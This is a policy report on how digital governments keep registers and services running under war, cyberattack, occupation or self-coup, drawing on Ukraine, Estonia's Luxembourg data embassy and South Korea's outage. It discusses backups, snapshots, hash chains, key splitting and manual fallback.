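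Recovery took far longer than AWS first suggested. On March 3 the company estimated that it would need at least a day to restore power and connections. It prioritized its main storage and database services, because many others depended on them, and advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions (Business Standard, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). In September it still could not restore the Bahrain facility and one of the UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers had lost data permanently.

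The strikes have not clearly changed the UAE's hosting policy. AWS is still one of FedAI's 17 partners. The target of running 90% of agents on secure government infrastructure would reduce dependence on foreign companies, but the Cabinet did not connect it with the war when announcing it in November. G42 and Microsoft advertise that their joint system keeps data processing inside the country. That protects the data from foreign courts and suppliers but leaves the servers within range of the same drones. A ministry that must keep all its data in the country could not have followed Amazon's advice to move to another region.

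## Ukraine's digital state in wartime

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine was in danger of losing the data centers its online services ran on to enemy attack, a danger the UAE would face four years later. Ukraine moved copies of its registers abroad, and most of its online services kept working. But it has also had long outages and lost territory where its registers no longer determine who owns a house.

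### Diia, Trembita and the servers at home

Diia, launched in 2020, is an app and website that Ukrainians use to carry identity documents on their phones and apply for public services. It gets most of its information from registers kept by other agencies, using Trembita, a data exchange layer modelled on X-Road. Agencies may not ask for a paper copy of a document that exists in digital form, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State Resilience*. This saves people trips to an office, but leaves them with fewer alternatives when a register is down.

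SCSP, an American policy organization, says in *Lessons Learned from Ukraine* that government services ran entirely on servers in government buildings until a week before the invasion. The law required certain government data to stay on servers inside the country. This made it harder for foreign companies and courts to access the data, but it also meant that an army advancing on Kyiv could capture or destroy the originals and the backups together.

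Ukraine already had more experience with serious cyberattacks than almost any other state. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through an infected update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program, and destroyed data at Ukrainian banks, businesses and government agencies. According to UA.News' *From NotPetya to Aeroflot* (2026), the attack cost about $10 billion worldwide.

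### Moving the registers abroad

Parliament passed a law on cloud services on February 17, 2022, a week before the invasion, but it came into force only on September 16, according to an analysis by the digital ministry. The Cabinet therefore issued a resolution on March 12 that let state and local bodies put their systems in foreign clouds (Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*). Three days later parliament passed Law No. 2130-IX, which let agencies run registers from foreign data centers and keep encrypted copies in Ukrainian embassies until six months after the end of martial law. The law banned copies in occupied territory, Russia and countries under Ukrainian sanctions. The official gazette did not publish it until June 30, and it took effect the next day.

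By then much of the data had left Ukraine. According to Amazon's account in The Stack's *AWS saves Ukraine data*, company staff met Ukrainian officials for lunch at the embassy in London on the day of the invasion and listed the most important applications on paper. Within 48 hours, three suitcase-sized storage devices had traveled from Dublin through Poland into Ukraine. Officials copied data onto them for transfer to Amazon's cloud. If these dates are right, they started about two weeks before the Cabinet's resolution. But C4ISRNET's *How the cloud saved Ukraine’s data from Russian attacks*, which draws on a Microsoft report, puts the evacuation a week before the invasion, and Chatham House also puts it shortly before. Different agencies may have moved their data at different times, with different companies.

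The usual figure for the data evacuation is 10 petabytes, but much of that was not government data. According to Babel's *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data from government agencies*, the figure covers 27 ministries, educational institutions and private companies. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, accounted for 4 petabytes, which it moved in less than 45 days (Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*). The digital ministry instead described the 10 petabytes as storage that Amazon had made available for backups of state registers, according to dev.ua's *Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud*.

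The records a state needs most take up much less space. A register of 40 million people with 10 kilobytes of text on each would fill 0.4 terabytes, and each of the three devices could hold up to 80 terabytes. The first delivery could therefore have held copies of the most important registers, if officials knew which ones those were and could reach the servers.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told an Amazon conference later that year that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud" (*Ukraine Tech Chief*). Iranian drones have since damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Ukraine's copies were safer mainly because they were in European countries that Russia was unwilling to bomb.

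### Diia during the invasion

The invasion displaced more than 12 million people, according to Mamediieva, an adviser to the digital ministry. Many could no longer visit the office that held their records, so applying online from anywhere had a large advantage over applying on paper. Diia added registration for displaced people, financial aid, claims for damaged property, war bonds, and television and radio broadcasts (Brookings' *Ukraine digital government is central to resilience*). Users could also report the positions of Russian troops. In the first weeks, workers in the regions worst hit by the fighting could apply through the app for a one-time payment of 6,500 hryvnia, then about $220.

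Diia had 19.8 million users by December 2023, 27% more than before the invasion, according to *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025). War bond sales through the app raised around $54 million. Jarnecki also says that 63% of the population used Diia, but he cites a January 2023 survey about state online services in general. By 2025 the app had about 22 million users and more than 140 services, according to Mamediieva. Millions of Ukrainians were still offline in 2024, according to a Brookings study published that year.

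Few of these evaluations are fully independent. Amazon supported Jarnecki's research, and Google is a donor to Brookings. Mamediieva also co-wrote *Digital resilience in wartime*, the main peer-reviewed paper on the subject, with the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan. Nobody seriously disputes that Diia kept working, but the literature covers new functions much more than outages.

Two of the most important registers, the company register and the property register, were not fully operational for more than two months after the invasion, according to Gurieieva, Nikolaichyk and colleagues (2022) in *Relaunch of registers opens opportunities for new transactions*. The Ukrainian government itself had restricted access, fearing that someone in captured territory would use it.

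### Attacks that got through

The cyberattacks began on January 14, 2022, 41 days before the invasion (AFCEA's *Ukraine*). Hackers put threatening messages on about 70 government websites, and others planted a wiper disguised as ransomware in government systems. In February, attackers flooded the websites of the defense ministry and two large state banks with traffic. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that Ukraine's army used. This disrupted military communications as the invasion began, but none of the attacks prevented the government from organizing the country's defense.

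On December 12, 2023, a cyberattack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off calls and internet access for its roughly 24 million mobile customers. Some bank terminals stopped working, and so did air-raid warnings in parts of the Kyiv and Sumy regions. Kyivstar restored its services in stages over eight days. Illia Vitiuk, who headed cybersecurity at the SBU, Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside Kyivstar's systems since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. He blamed Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. People whose phones had no connection could not reach Diia's servers, even if those servers were running normally abroad.

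A year later, on December 19, 2024, hackers disabled the justice ministry's base registers, which record births, marriages, companies, inheritances and property rights. The town of Chuhuiv, near Kharkiv, told residents they could not register a business or a home, obtain a civil status certificate, re-register a car or use the state's compensation program for damaged housing (Chuhuiv community's *A number of services at the Administrative Service Centers are temporarily unavailable*). Notaries could still certify wills, powers of attorney and signatures, since these did not require a check against the registers. But nobody could sell property or lease it long term, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025).

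The government initially expected recovery to take about two weeks. Staff planned to validate the backups and start restoring data on December 24 (Romanenko (2024), in *Russia's biggest cyber attack on Ukraine*). The first three registers, all for notaries, came back on December 30, followed by civil status registration on January 4 and the company register on January 9, according to Ukrinform's *Justice Ministry finalizing recovery of databases after Russian cyberattack*. On January 20, 32 days after the attack, the ministry announced that all the registers were working. Even then, it limited notaries' access to the property register while enforcement officers entered the debts and court orders that had accumulated during the outage (Ukrainian News' *Access of notaries and state registrars to State Register of Real Property*). Without that limit, debtors could have sold property that courts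 had already frozen.

XakNet, a pro-Russian hacking group, claimed to have deleted the databases and backups kept in Poland. Olha Stefanishyna, the justice minister, said no data had been lost. Her ministry had an obvious interest in reassuring property owners, but the successful restoration suggests that at least one good copy survived. Even with good backups, recovery was slow because staff also had to rebuild the systems and check that the copies were sound.

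### Impostors and false alarms

Ukraine's cyber response team, CERT-UA, handled 4,800 cyber incidents from January to September 2026, up from 3,900 a year earlier (Interfax-Ukraine's *CERT-UA handles 22.4% more cyber incidents in Jan-Sept 2026 year-on-year* (2026)). That count includes phishing emails as well as break-ins, so it does not measure how much damage the attackers did.

Some attackers have impersonated Ukrainian authorities to give orders. In March 2022 hackers posted a crude fake video in which President Zelensky told his soldiers to lay down their arms. Zelensky released a real video the same day, and no unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake. In May 2026 officials and soldiers received emails disguised as a mandatory order from CERT-UA to inspect their computers (Interfax-Ukraine, *CERT-UA reports attackers send emails to govt agencies allegedly from their team*,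 2026). The real CERT-UA told recipients not to open anything. In both cases, the impersonated authority could quickly disown the message.

On November 1, 2026, someone used Ukraine's national air-raid app to send false warnings of a radiation hazard, street fighting in Kyiv and a missile launch. Ukraine's strategic communications center blamed Russia, partly because one of the messages was in Russian (Cotidianul's *Atac cibernetic asupra aplicațiilor de urgență din Ucraina și Rusia*). Russia's emergency app sent false alerts the same night, and Zelensky later confirmed that Ukraine had hacked it in retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine. For a short time, the hackers of Ukraine's app controlled something like the radio station in Singh's account of coups. If their false alerts had announced a change of government, they might have caused real confusion until the air force reported the interference.

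### Dependence on foreign companies

Western governments would not send troops, but they and Western companies helped directly with Ukraine's cyber defense (Beecroft 2022). Microsoft alone gave technical support worth more than half a billion dollars, according to NATO CCDCOE's *Ukraine’s Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026). In 2025, the center surveyed 39 people at 21 Ukrainian organizations, more than 85% of which relied heavily on American technology providers. The sample is small, but it includes people from the government, the army, business and civil society.

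Several technical experts told NATO CCDCOE that changing providers would mean rebuilding their systems from scratch. Some organizations did not know who would pay once free or subsidized support ended. Most respondents still preferred this dependence to keeping everything in Ukraine, because they considered Russian attacks a greater danger to their data than foreign courts.

Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the clearest example of the risk. Musk declined to activate it for a Ukrainian operation against Russia's Black Sea fleet. A supplier with that much control can stop a government from carrying out a decision. A smaller state without Ukraine's allies would probably get less help and have even less influence over its suppliers.

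In February 2025 the Ukrainian government nonetheless adopted rules that allow state registers to stay in foreign data centers after the war (dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*). Its AI assistant, Diia.AI, runs on Google's Gemini model, according to Odessa Journal, so foreign companies now supply part of the service as well as the storage.

### Records under occupation

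Russian forces took Kherson at the start of March 2022, along with local data centers and network equipment. They set up no civilian institutions at first, and the Ukrainian heads of local communities kept essential services running (Centre for Information Resilience, *Life Under Occupation Part 2*, 2024). The occupiers then abducted dozens of mayors and other local officials across the south. Their appointees moved into the Ukrainian offices, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *In Southern Ukraine, Russian Occupation Policy Takes Shape (Part Three)*.

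Holding the offices did not let the Russian occupiers govern through Ukraine's national systems, and they mostly replaced those systems. They routed Kherson's internet traffic through Russia and created notarial districts under Russian law to re-register property. They also seized the post offices and set up their own postal service, ransacked Ukrainian banks, and opened branches of a Russian bank in some of the buildings (IWPR's *Collaboration, Theft and Corruption*). By March 2025 Russia had 106 migration offices and 32 traffic police units in the occupied territories and was moving driver and vehicle data into its national databases (Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Builds Coercive State Apparatus in Ukraine's Occupied Territories*).

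One report suggests that the occupiers lacked good data at first. Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian troops in the Kherson region were using a supposed electricity-saving program to list where people lived, and threatening to cut off those who would not sign (The Kyiv Independent's *General Staff*). This claim comes from one side in the war, but an army with a working copy of the population register would have had less need to go door to door. Captured local files could still be dangerous. Residents of several occupied towns described soldiers searching for veterans and activists with lists of names, though it is usually unclear where the lists came from.

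Paper records caused problems too. Before 2013, local technical inventory bureaus recorded who owned a home, mostly in paper files. Many of those files are now behind Russian lines, and parliament has had to consider a bill on registering ownership when nobody can reach them (Verkhovna Rada's *Comparative Table of Proposals of the Temporary Special Commission*). An owner listed in the electronic register can prove her title from anywhere in the country. But neither a paper nor an electronic Ukrainian record gets her back into a flat in Mariupol, because the police there enforce the Russian record.

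The occupation authorities' computers have proved vulnerable too. Sources in Ukraine's military intelligence claim that its hackers wiped the servers of the Russian-installed government in Crimea and took more than 100 terabytes of files in a later break-in (Kyiv Post). No independent party has confirmed the extent of either operation.

### Who could close the registers

A notary in Kherson had a valid key and a lawful login on the day Russian troops arrived. Soldiers could have forced him at gunpoint to transfer a factory to a new owner, and the signature would have been genuine. Suppose 300 notaries and registrars were in captured towns, and each had a 1% chance of being forced to make a false entry in the first week. The chance of at least one false entry would be 95%. Shutting the registers for everyone was therefore reasonable, although it halted lawful business in the rest of the country.

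Kyiv then reopened access selectively. From March 6, only registrars on an official list, which the government had not yet published, could register companies (CMS's *Ukraine modifies state registration procedures for legal entities during martial law* (2022)). In April the government let a limited number of notaries deal with valuable property again. In October Cabinet Resolution 1162 shut off the vehicle register in areas chosen by the interior ministry. These measures also affected loyal officials. According to Ukraine's ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, authorities that had fled occupied areas and were still serving their residents from elsewhere regained access to the justice ministry's base registers only in 2025.

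The approach worked because the people who controlled access were in Kyiv and opposed the invader. The great majority of Ukraine's officials recognized one government as lawful, and the invader had no claim to their obedience. The case is strong evidence that a digital state in that position can keep an occupier out of its national registers, at least if the capital holds.

A justice minister attempting a self-coup would already have the powers that Kyiv used against the occupiers. He could remove independent notaries from the list, keep the new list secret and cite the security of the registers. Copies of the registers held abroad might not stop him, because under the 2022 law the agencies that own the registers sign the contracts with foreign cloud companies. A company such as Amazon would have little basis for refusing a properly authorized instruction from a ministry that is its customer.

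## Copies abroad and manual operation at home

Ukraine copied its registers to other countries under the threat of invasion. In peacetime, Estonia opened the world's first data embassy, and it now plans to run its most important services from abroad if an enemy occupies the country. A copy abroad does little for someone who needs an ambulance while the network is down, so a state also needs manual fallback, which means doing the work with people, paper or offline tools. Both measures can keep a function going after the state loses a system. Whether they also hinder a usurper depends on who can activate them and on what someone with valid rights can do to them before then.

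### The servers in Luxembourg

Estonia owns the servers in its data embassy and treats them as an extension of its government cloud. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, Estonia wanted to be able to run critical services on them as well as store backups. No diplomats work there, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Estonia's Digital Embassies and the Concept of Sovereignty* (2019) describes the site as a data center that backs up government networks. The servers hold copies of the country's laws and its registers of people, land, businesses, taxes, pensions and identity documents.

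The agreement that Estonia and Luxembourg signed in June 2017 gives the server room much the same protection as an embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and its courts cannot order a search or seizure of the equipment. The two countries needed a separate treaty because the server room is not a diplomatic mission, so the Vienna Convention that protects embassies does not cover it.

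These immunities keep Luxembourg's police out, but Estonia still depends on its host for electricity, network connections and physical security. A hostile host could cut the power without entering the room. When the idea of digital embassies was new, Estonian officials wanted to discuss whether host countries would take responsibility for security, as they do for ordinary embassies (Postimees' *Estonia to establish digital embassies*).

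Estonia also considered a "virtual embassy" in a privately owned cloud, according to a joint report by the Estonian government and Microsoft. A large commercial cloud can absorb floods of traffic like those of 2007, but the treaty with Luxembourg does not protect a company's data center in another country.

*Critical Digital Sovereignties* argues that the data embassy is partly branding, because it presents Estonia as a borderless virtual state and draws the West's attention to the threat from Russia. That may well be right, but a copy of the land register would be useful after an invasion whatever Estonia's motives for making it.

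### From stored copies to running services

A government in exile that had only a stored copy of the pension register could look up what it owed the retired teacher but could not pay her. It would also need the pension software, a working payment system and staff who know how to run both. When Estonia's data embassy was still being planned, the owners of the country's critical databases told auditors they probably could not get their stored copies working quickly, because they would also need the software and technical support (ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*).

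RIA's *How to make public services more resilient* compares an online service to a chain in which every link needs a backup, from the data center's power supply to the user's internet connection. One easily forgotten link is X-Road's central server, without which registers running abroad could not exchange data for long. People would also need to log in and sign digitally. The joint report with Microsoft says identity services must keep working during a crisis, partly because 98% of Estonian banking transactions take place online.

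Microsoft and Estonia have tested moving services to another location in the cloud (failover) and back (failback), according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017). Failback can be harder, because staff have to bring home every change made abroad without overwriting good data. The tests are evidence that some services can move, although the account comes from the company that sells the cloud service. Peacetime tests also do not show what would happen if the staff had fled and half the users were offline.

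In December 2015, Reuters' *With an eye on Russia, Estonia seeks security in computing cloud* reported that Estonia would upload much of its data so that the country could be run from abroad if necessary. In November 2026, Politico reported that Estonia was preparing to make this possible for its critical services. According to SITA's *Aj keby Rusko obsadilo celú krajinu, digitálny štát má fungovať ďalej* (2026), a Slovak news agency's summary of the Politico article, the existing system mainly protects the data from loss, while the new one would let officials keep working with it.

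The Estonian name for the strategy is *hukukindlus*, roughly "the ability to withstand ruin." The government is building secure applications on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and its own state cloud, and intends to run them in Luxembourg and elsewhere in Europe. Tõnu Grünberg, who helped design the strategy as a senior official, said the goal was to stay online whatever happened, even if data centers were destroyed or enemy soldiers were in the country. Allan Allmere, an adviser at the justice ministry, was more cautious, saying that no country can prepare for every risk and that Estonia must at least preserve a trustworthy foundation from which to rebuild the digital state.

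Allmere's goal is much easier to reach, because a government could rebuild from good copies over several months, while staying online requires working software, current data and trained staff on the day of the invasion. Neither SITA nor UA.News' *Estonia prepares public services to operate from abroad in case of occupation* gives a completion date or explains who could order the switch. The plan also makes Estonia more dependent on two American companies, though its own cloud should help if either withdraws. According to the Ukrainian news site NV, Grünberg left government and in November became head of Levira, an Estonian supplier of technical infrastructure, so he may now have a commercial interest in this kind of work.

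Countries want copies abroad for different reasons. Monaco covers about three quarters of a square mile, so a disaster that destroyed its servers would probably threaten any backup in the country too. It planned to open a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2020, according to Euronews (2019). Estonia is large enough to protect its data from a fire with a second data center at home, but it needs a foreign site mainly because an army could take both. Britain and Norway have said they are exploring whether to store secure government data in digital embassies in each other's countries, according to SITA.

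### The Oxford paper and its authors

*Government Resilience in the Digital Age*, a 2024 paper published with the Oxford Internet Institute, makes seven recommendations, including digitizing essential services and registers first, letting officials work remotely, treating internet access as critical infrastructure, and managing the risks from suppliers. Keegan McBride, a co-author and Oxford lecturer, said a state that adopted the recommendations could run its core digital services even if it lost its territory for a long time (McBride and Raieste).

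The other three authors were a senior vice president at Nortal, the head of information security at the state's IT center, and the chief technology officer of the Estonian economics ministry. Nortal built much of the technology behind Estonia's digital services, according to DW's *World's first 'data embassy'*, and could expect more business if other governments followed the paper's advice. All three had helped to build, buy or protect systems of the kind the paper recommends, though this does not make its advice wrong.

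The claim about territory is right for some functions. A government in exile could prove citizenship, pay refugees and record who owned a house before the occupation, but it could not evict the occupier's tenant, as Ukrainian owners in Mariupol have found. According to the full text, which Nortal hosts, success also depends on organizational and policy changes, which may prove harder than the technology.

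Officials who can do their jobs from a hotel in Stockholm can keep a government going, but remote access also raises the risk of seizure, because an intruder with a stolen login can work from anywhere. None of the seven recommendations is to keep a manual alternative, though the Estonian white paper of 2026, which shares several authors with the Oxford paper, does recommend one.

### A false entry reaches Luxembourg within the hour

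Replication means copying each change from the main database to a second one, either immediately or at short intervals. The software copies every change the main database accepts, whether it is a lawful correction or a malicious alteration. A snapshot is a copy of the database at one moment, and later changes to the database do not affect it.

Suppose an official with valid access rights removes 500 people from the pension register at 2:20 p.m. on June 1. The register is copied to Luxembourg every hour, so by shortly after 3 p.m. they are missing from that copy too. The agency also takes a snapshot every midnight. On the afternoon of June 11, a journalist asks about the missing pensioners.

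The last snapshot that still contains them is from the first minute of June 1. If the agency deletes snapshots after seven days, that one is gone, and every copy the state has is false. If it keeps snapshots for 30 days, that one still exists, but restoring the whole register from it would also erase more than ten days of lawful changes. At 2,000 changes a day, the state would lose about 21,000 births, deaths, new claims and corrected addresses.

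The staff would do better to use the snapshots to find the false changes and reverse only those. If they know one victim's name, they can check whether she is still in a snapshot from the middle of the period, then repeat this in the earlier or later half. Four lookups are enough to identify the day. Comparing the snapshots from either side of that day gives about 2,500 changes to examine, of which 500 are false. The log should show which account made them.

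The same arrangement protects well against a fire. If the building in Tallinn had burned down on June 1, the state would have lost about an hour of changes at most with hourly replication, but could have lost most of a day's with a midnight snapshot. A state therefore needs both, and has to base how long it keeps snapshots on how long a malicious change could go unnoticed. In Albania, intruders were in the network for 14 months. Thirty daily snapshots would all have contained any false entries made in the first year, so an agency should also keep some monthly or yearly copies.

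Snapshots don't protect a register if the official who can change it can also delete them. The agency can set its storage to block deletion before a fixed date, or give control of the old snapshots to people outside the agency. The second method protects better against a minister, who can tell the agency's administrators to change the setting for future snapshots and then wait for the locks on the old ones to expire.

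### Which version is the original

Suppose the copies in Tallinn and Luxembourg later disagree about who owned a house in January. An integrity record can help to show which copy somebody altered. It uses the same method that reduces a document to a short string of digits before someone signs it. For each new entry, the register's software calculates

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ, timeₙ)

where H is the function that produces the string, called a hash, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Each hash therefore depends on everything before it. If someone rewrites January's entry in March, every later hash changes too. A time-stamping service can sign the latest hash to prove that it existed at a certain moment.

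An administrator who controls the register could recalculate all the hashes after changing the entry. The agency therefore has to store some hashes with other institutions, for example by sending the February 1 hash to a court and a foreign archive. Anyone can then recalculate the chain from each copy of the register. If only the Luxembourg copy produces the hash that the court received, somebody has altered the Tallinn copy since February 1. According to Postimees, RIA's head suggested digital signatures and time stamps for this purpose when Estonia was first planning its data embassies.

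In a white paper, Raieste and colleagues recommend signing every important entry where officials make it and chaining it to earlier entries. They say this would let anyone verify a record without trusting the register's operator, so that a break-in could be "detected, bounded and reversed." The chain is a good defense against secret edits to old records. But like any signed record, it proves only whose key signed an entry and when, so it cannot expose a false entry that an official signs with his own key.

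That proof can still help repair the damage. If soldiers forced notaries in an occupied town to sign transfers from March 1 onward, the lawful government could declare those transfers void and use the time stamps to find them all. A court that found the official's 500 removals unlawful could void and trace them in the same way. In both cases, somebody with authority has to decide that technically valid entries do not count.

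### Two governments and one copy

A data embassy works best when everyone agrees who the government is. Suppose an occupier appoints ministers in Tallinn while the elected cabinet escapes to Stockholm, and both order the administrators in Luxembourg to give them access. The treaty protects the servers of the Republic of Estonia, but which cabinet represents the republic is a political question. In practice, Luxembourg would have to decide which cabinet's representatives to let into the building.

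Estonia has relied on foreign hosts before. After the Soviet Union annexed the country in 1940, the United States refused to recognize the annexation, and the Estonian consulate in New York kept working until independence returned in 1991. Britain also withheld legal recognition, but in the late 1960s it used gold that the Baltic states had deposited in London to settle British claims against the Soviet Union, and it didn't compensate them until 1992. A friendly host can therefore protect a lost state's property for decades, or dispose of it when the host's interests change.

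A Russian occupation of Estonia would probably be an easy case for Luxembourg, which hosts copies of Estonia's data and belongs to NATO and the EU. A self-coup would be much harder. If an Estonian prime minister suspended parliament and dismissed the courts, he would still control the ministries, embassies and passwords, and his instructions would reach Luxembourg through the usual channels. When Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to speak for Venezuela over its gold at the Bank of England, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that British courts had to follow the government's recognition of Guaidó. A host country can refuse an incumbent, but the matter may take years to settle, and few governments would refuse one quickly.

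Engineers call a version of this problem split brain. If the connection between two replicas breaks, both may start accepting changes as the main copy, leaving the state with two conflicting land registers. A common solution is to have three sites and let only a majority accept changes. That works for a cut cable but could be disastrous in an invasion. If two of the three sites were in Estonia and the occupier captured both, the occupier would hold the majority and the software would stop the Luxembourg site from accepting changes. At least two of the three sites should therefore be abroad, or people outside the country should be able to override the rule.

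Control of the copy abroad can also depend on who holds the keys. Suppose the government encrypts the Luxembourg copy and splits the key among five holders, so that any three can unlock it together but any two learn nothing about the key. If each holder has an independent 20% chance of falling under a usurper's control, the usurper has about a 6% chance of getting three or more shares, compared with 20% if one person held the whole key. The lawful government has about a 94% chance of keeping enough shares to unlock the copy. The split gives no protection if all five holders work for the minister seizing power, so some shares should go to parliament, the Supreme Court and the Chancellor of Justice.

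Even this arrangement controls only the copy in Luxembourg, which a prime minister attempting a self-coup may never need because he already has the original in Tallinn. An independent group of key holders could preserve an accurate record for later or help a parliament in exile, but it could not stop him from governing through the systems at home.

### Estonia without data connections

On January 23, 2026, the National Audit Office of Estonia published the public part of *Riigi teenuste toimimine andmeside katkemise korral*, an audit of what would happen if data connections failed across the country. The office found that the services it examined would generally remain available but become much slower. In a full outage, phone calls would fail too.

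| Function | Without data connections | What officials have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | People may have to go to a police, fire or ambulance station, and the emergency center logs incidents on paper | Failure of the information systems, but not of data connections |
| Public warnings | Public radio works, but text alerts do not, and nobody can start the sirens centrally | The Rescue Board has not tried its other way of starting the sirens |
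| Payments between banks | The central bank can pass on payment information by a much slower method | Part of the method |
| Card payments | Not guaranteed, so people would need cash | Banks are still developing a solution |
| Treasury payments | Paper instructions or cash | Handing out cash to government agencies |

The treasury pays state employees' salaries and pays for goods and services. The Social Insurance Board pays pensions itself, so the teacher's pension needs a separate fallback. The auditors also did not check whether enough cash would be available, which matters because the finance minister said cash was the only alternative in a complete outage.

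Some of the plans lack practical details. The justice ministry wants telecom companies to restore the emergency centers first, but neither its plan nor theirs explains how they would do it or what they would need. The plans also do not cover how the companies would get fuel. The ministry did not always fix the problems that earlier exercises had exposed. The justice minister replied that she saw no need to amend the emergency plan for now, but said the ministry would take the recommendations into account when it approved the companies' new plans. The interior ministry is considering whether to rehearse emergency calls and public warnings without data connections.

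The National Audit Office of Estonia, in its press release *The state can maintain a number of critical services* (2026), urged a digital state to prepare consciously for suddenly having to work without the internet. Raieste and colleagues go further and want the law to list the functions a country cannot lose, with a tested fallback for each and a public schedule of rehearsals. They call an untested fallback "a hope." Estonia's sirens and part of its emergency call service currently have no tested fallback.

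### Hospitals and disease reports

Estonian hospitals have held exercises in which all their information systems are down for several days. Kristjan Hinn, head of information security at the North Estonia Medical Center, told ERR News that doctors can still provide care with pen and paper, but the hospital could not treat as many patients. He gave no figure, but the reduction is probably large because laboratories, X-ray departments and wards exchange results through connected systems, and staff would have to carry each result by hand.

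South Korea had to improvise after the Daejeon fire disabled its national system for reporting infectious diseases from September 26 to October 28, 2025. A second site was under development but not fully working. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency told doctors to report the most dangerous diseases, such as Ebola, to its 1339 telephone hotline. Within 24 hours it also built online forms for the more common ones. Hospitals and clinics phoned or faxed their cases to local health centers, whose staff entered the essential facts in the forms. Designated hospitals and clinics uploaded spreadsheets about flu and COVID-19, and the agency published its weekly reports without interruption.

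The agency later compared the emergency figures with those in the restored system. For 21 diseases, the forms had recorded 3,913 cases and the restored system contained 4,098, a difference of about 4.5%. The forms had 1,663 cases of chickenpox, compared with 1,772 in the system, and 350 cases of hepatitis C, compared with 401. Laboratories probably confirmed some of the missing cases only later.

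The agency also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of totals, but the correlation would have been 1 even if the forms had missed exactly half the cases of every disease. The totals themselves are better evidence, and they suggest that the improvised system missed few cases overall. They do not show whether reports arrived more slowly, and the agency had no formal measure of response times.

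This was only partly manual, because the forms ran on the commercial services of Naver and Google. They would have failed in the kind of outage the Estonian auditors considered. They worked because the fire had destroyed government computers but not the internet, and because local health centers still had staff who knew which doctors to call. The agency also counted cases without collecting names or identity numbers. A pension office could not have done the same, because it has to know whom it is paying.

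### What a pension office would need

To pay pensions by hand, an office needs printed forms, a recent list of pensioners that it can read offline, staff who know the rules, and cash or a bank that accepts paper instructions. Printing forms in advance costs very little and would have spared Costa Rica's importers a ten-day wait. Keeping enough trained staff costs much more.

Suppose a pension agency normally decides 1,000 claims a day with software, and its 20 caseworkers can each decide 14 a day by hand. During an outage they decide 280 a day, so after ten working days 7,200 claims are waiting. If the repaired system can handle 1,100 claims a day and 1,000 new ones still arrive each day, clearing the backlog takes another 72 working days. The agency could avoid most of the hardship by deciding urgent claims first. If a fifth of claimants have no other income, they file 200 claims a day,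 which the caseworkers can manage.

Staff also lose the skills needed for manual operation. A caseworker hired after the agency went digital may never have calculated a pension by hand, and those who have will eventually retire. The problem becomes worse if AI agents take over the decisions. If the UAE came to rely on each employee doing the work of ten, as its minister of Cabinet affairs expects, a failure of the agents would leave it with a tenth of the staff it needed. Regular rehearsals slow the loss of skills, but they take staff away from their normal work.

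If outages were the only risk, a state could reasonably keep manual capacity for just urgent payments, emergency calls and a few other functions. The threat of seizure is a reason to keep somewhat more, because people who can do a job without the system can also notice when the system is wrong. If each regional office keeps last month's list of pensioners offline, a clerk can compare it with the new list before payday and ask why 500 names have disappeared. In the snapshot example, she might notice before the journalist did, if payday fell within those ten days. The lists need protection, since an occupier could use them to find people, as the Germans did with the Dutch population register.

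A clerk who notices a suspicious change can do little about it if she has to pay whatever the screen shows. When a pension cut looks suspicious, she needs a legal right to keep paying the old amount until someone outside the ministry has reviewed the change. This would sometimes delay a lawful correction and send money to people who really had died, but the state can afford such mistakes when the pension is a few hundred euros a month.

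Manual work also gives dishonest insiders an opportunity. Paper instructions to the treasury lack the digital system's signatures and logs, and Estonia's National Audit Office warns that the treasury would depend on agencies to send correct, verified details of payees and amounts. To avoid a digital trail, a minister could order the system offline, blame a cyberattack and send payment instructions on paper. Numbered forms, signatures from two people in different agencies, and a later check of every paper payment against the restored system would make this riskier.

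The power to declare an outage therefore matters as much as the forms. Raieste and colleagues want a regulator to be able to suspend an unsafe system or force it onto its fallback, temporarily and subject to court review. A regulator loyal to a usurper could use that power to shut down an identity provider his opponents relied on. Judges might reverse the decision, but only after some delay.

Estonia has made organizations partly responsible for keeping themselves running in a crisis. Erkki Tori, the coordination director at the Government Office, told ERR News that agencies, local governments and businesses have been assigned their crisis tasks in advance and should not wait for instructions. This arrangement was meant for disasters and war, but in a self-coup, a local office that could start manual work on its own authority might keep paying people whom the ministry had cut off, at least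 until its cash ran out or police intervened.
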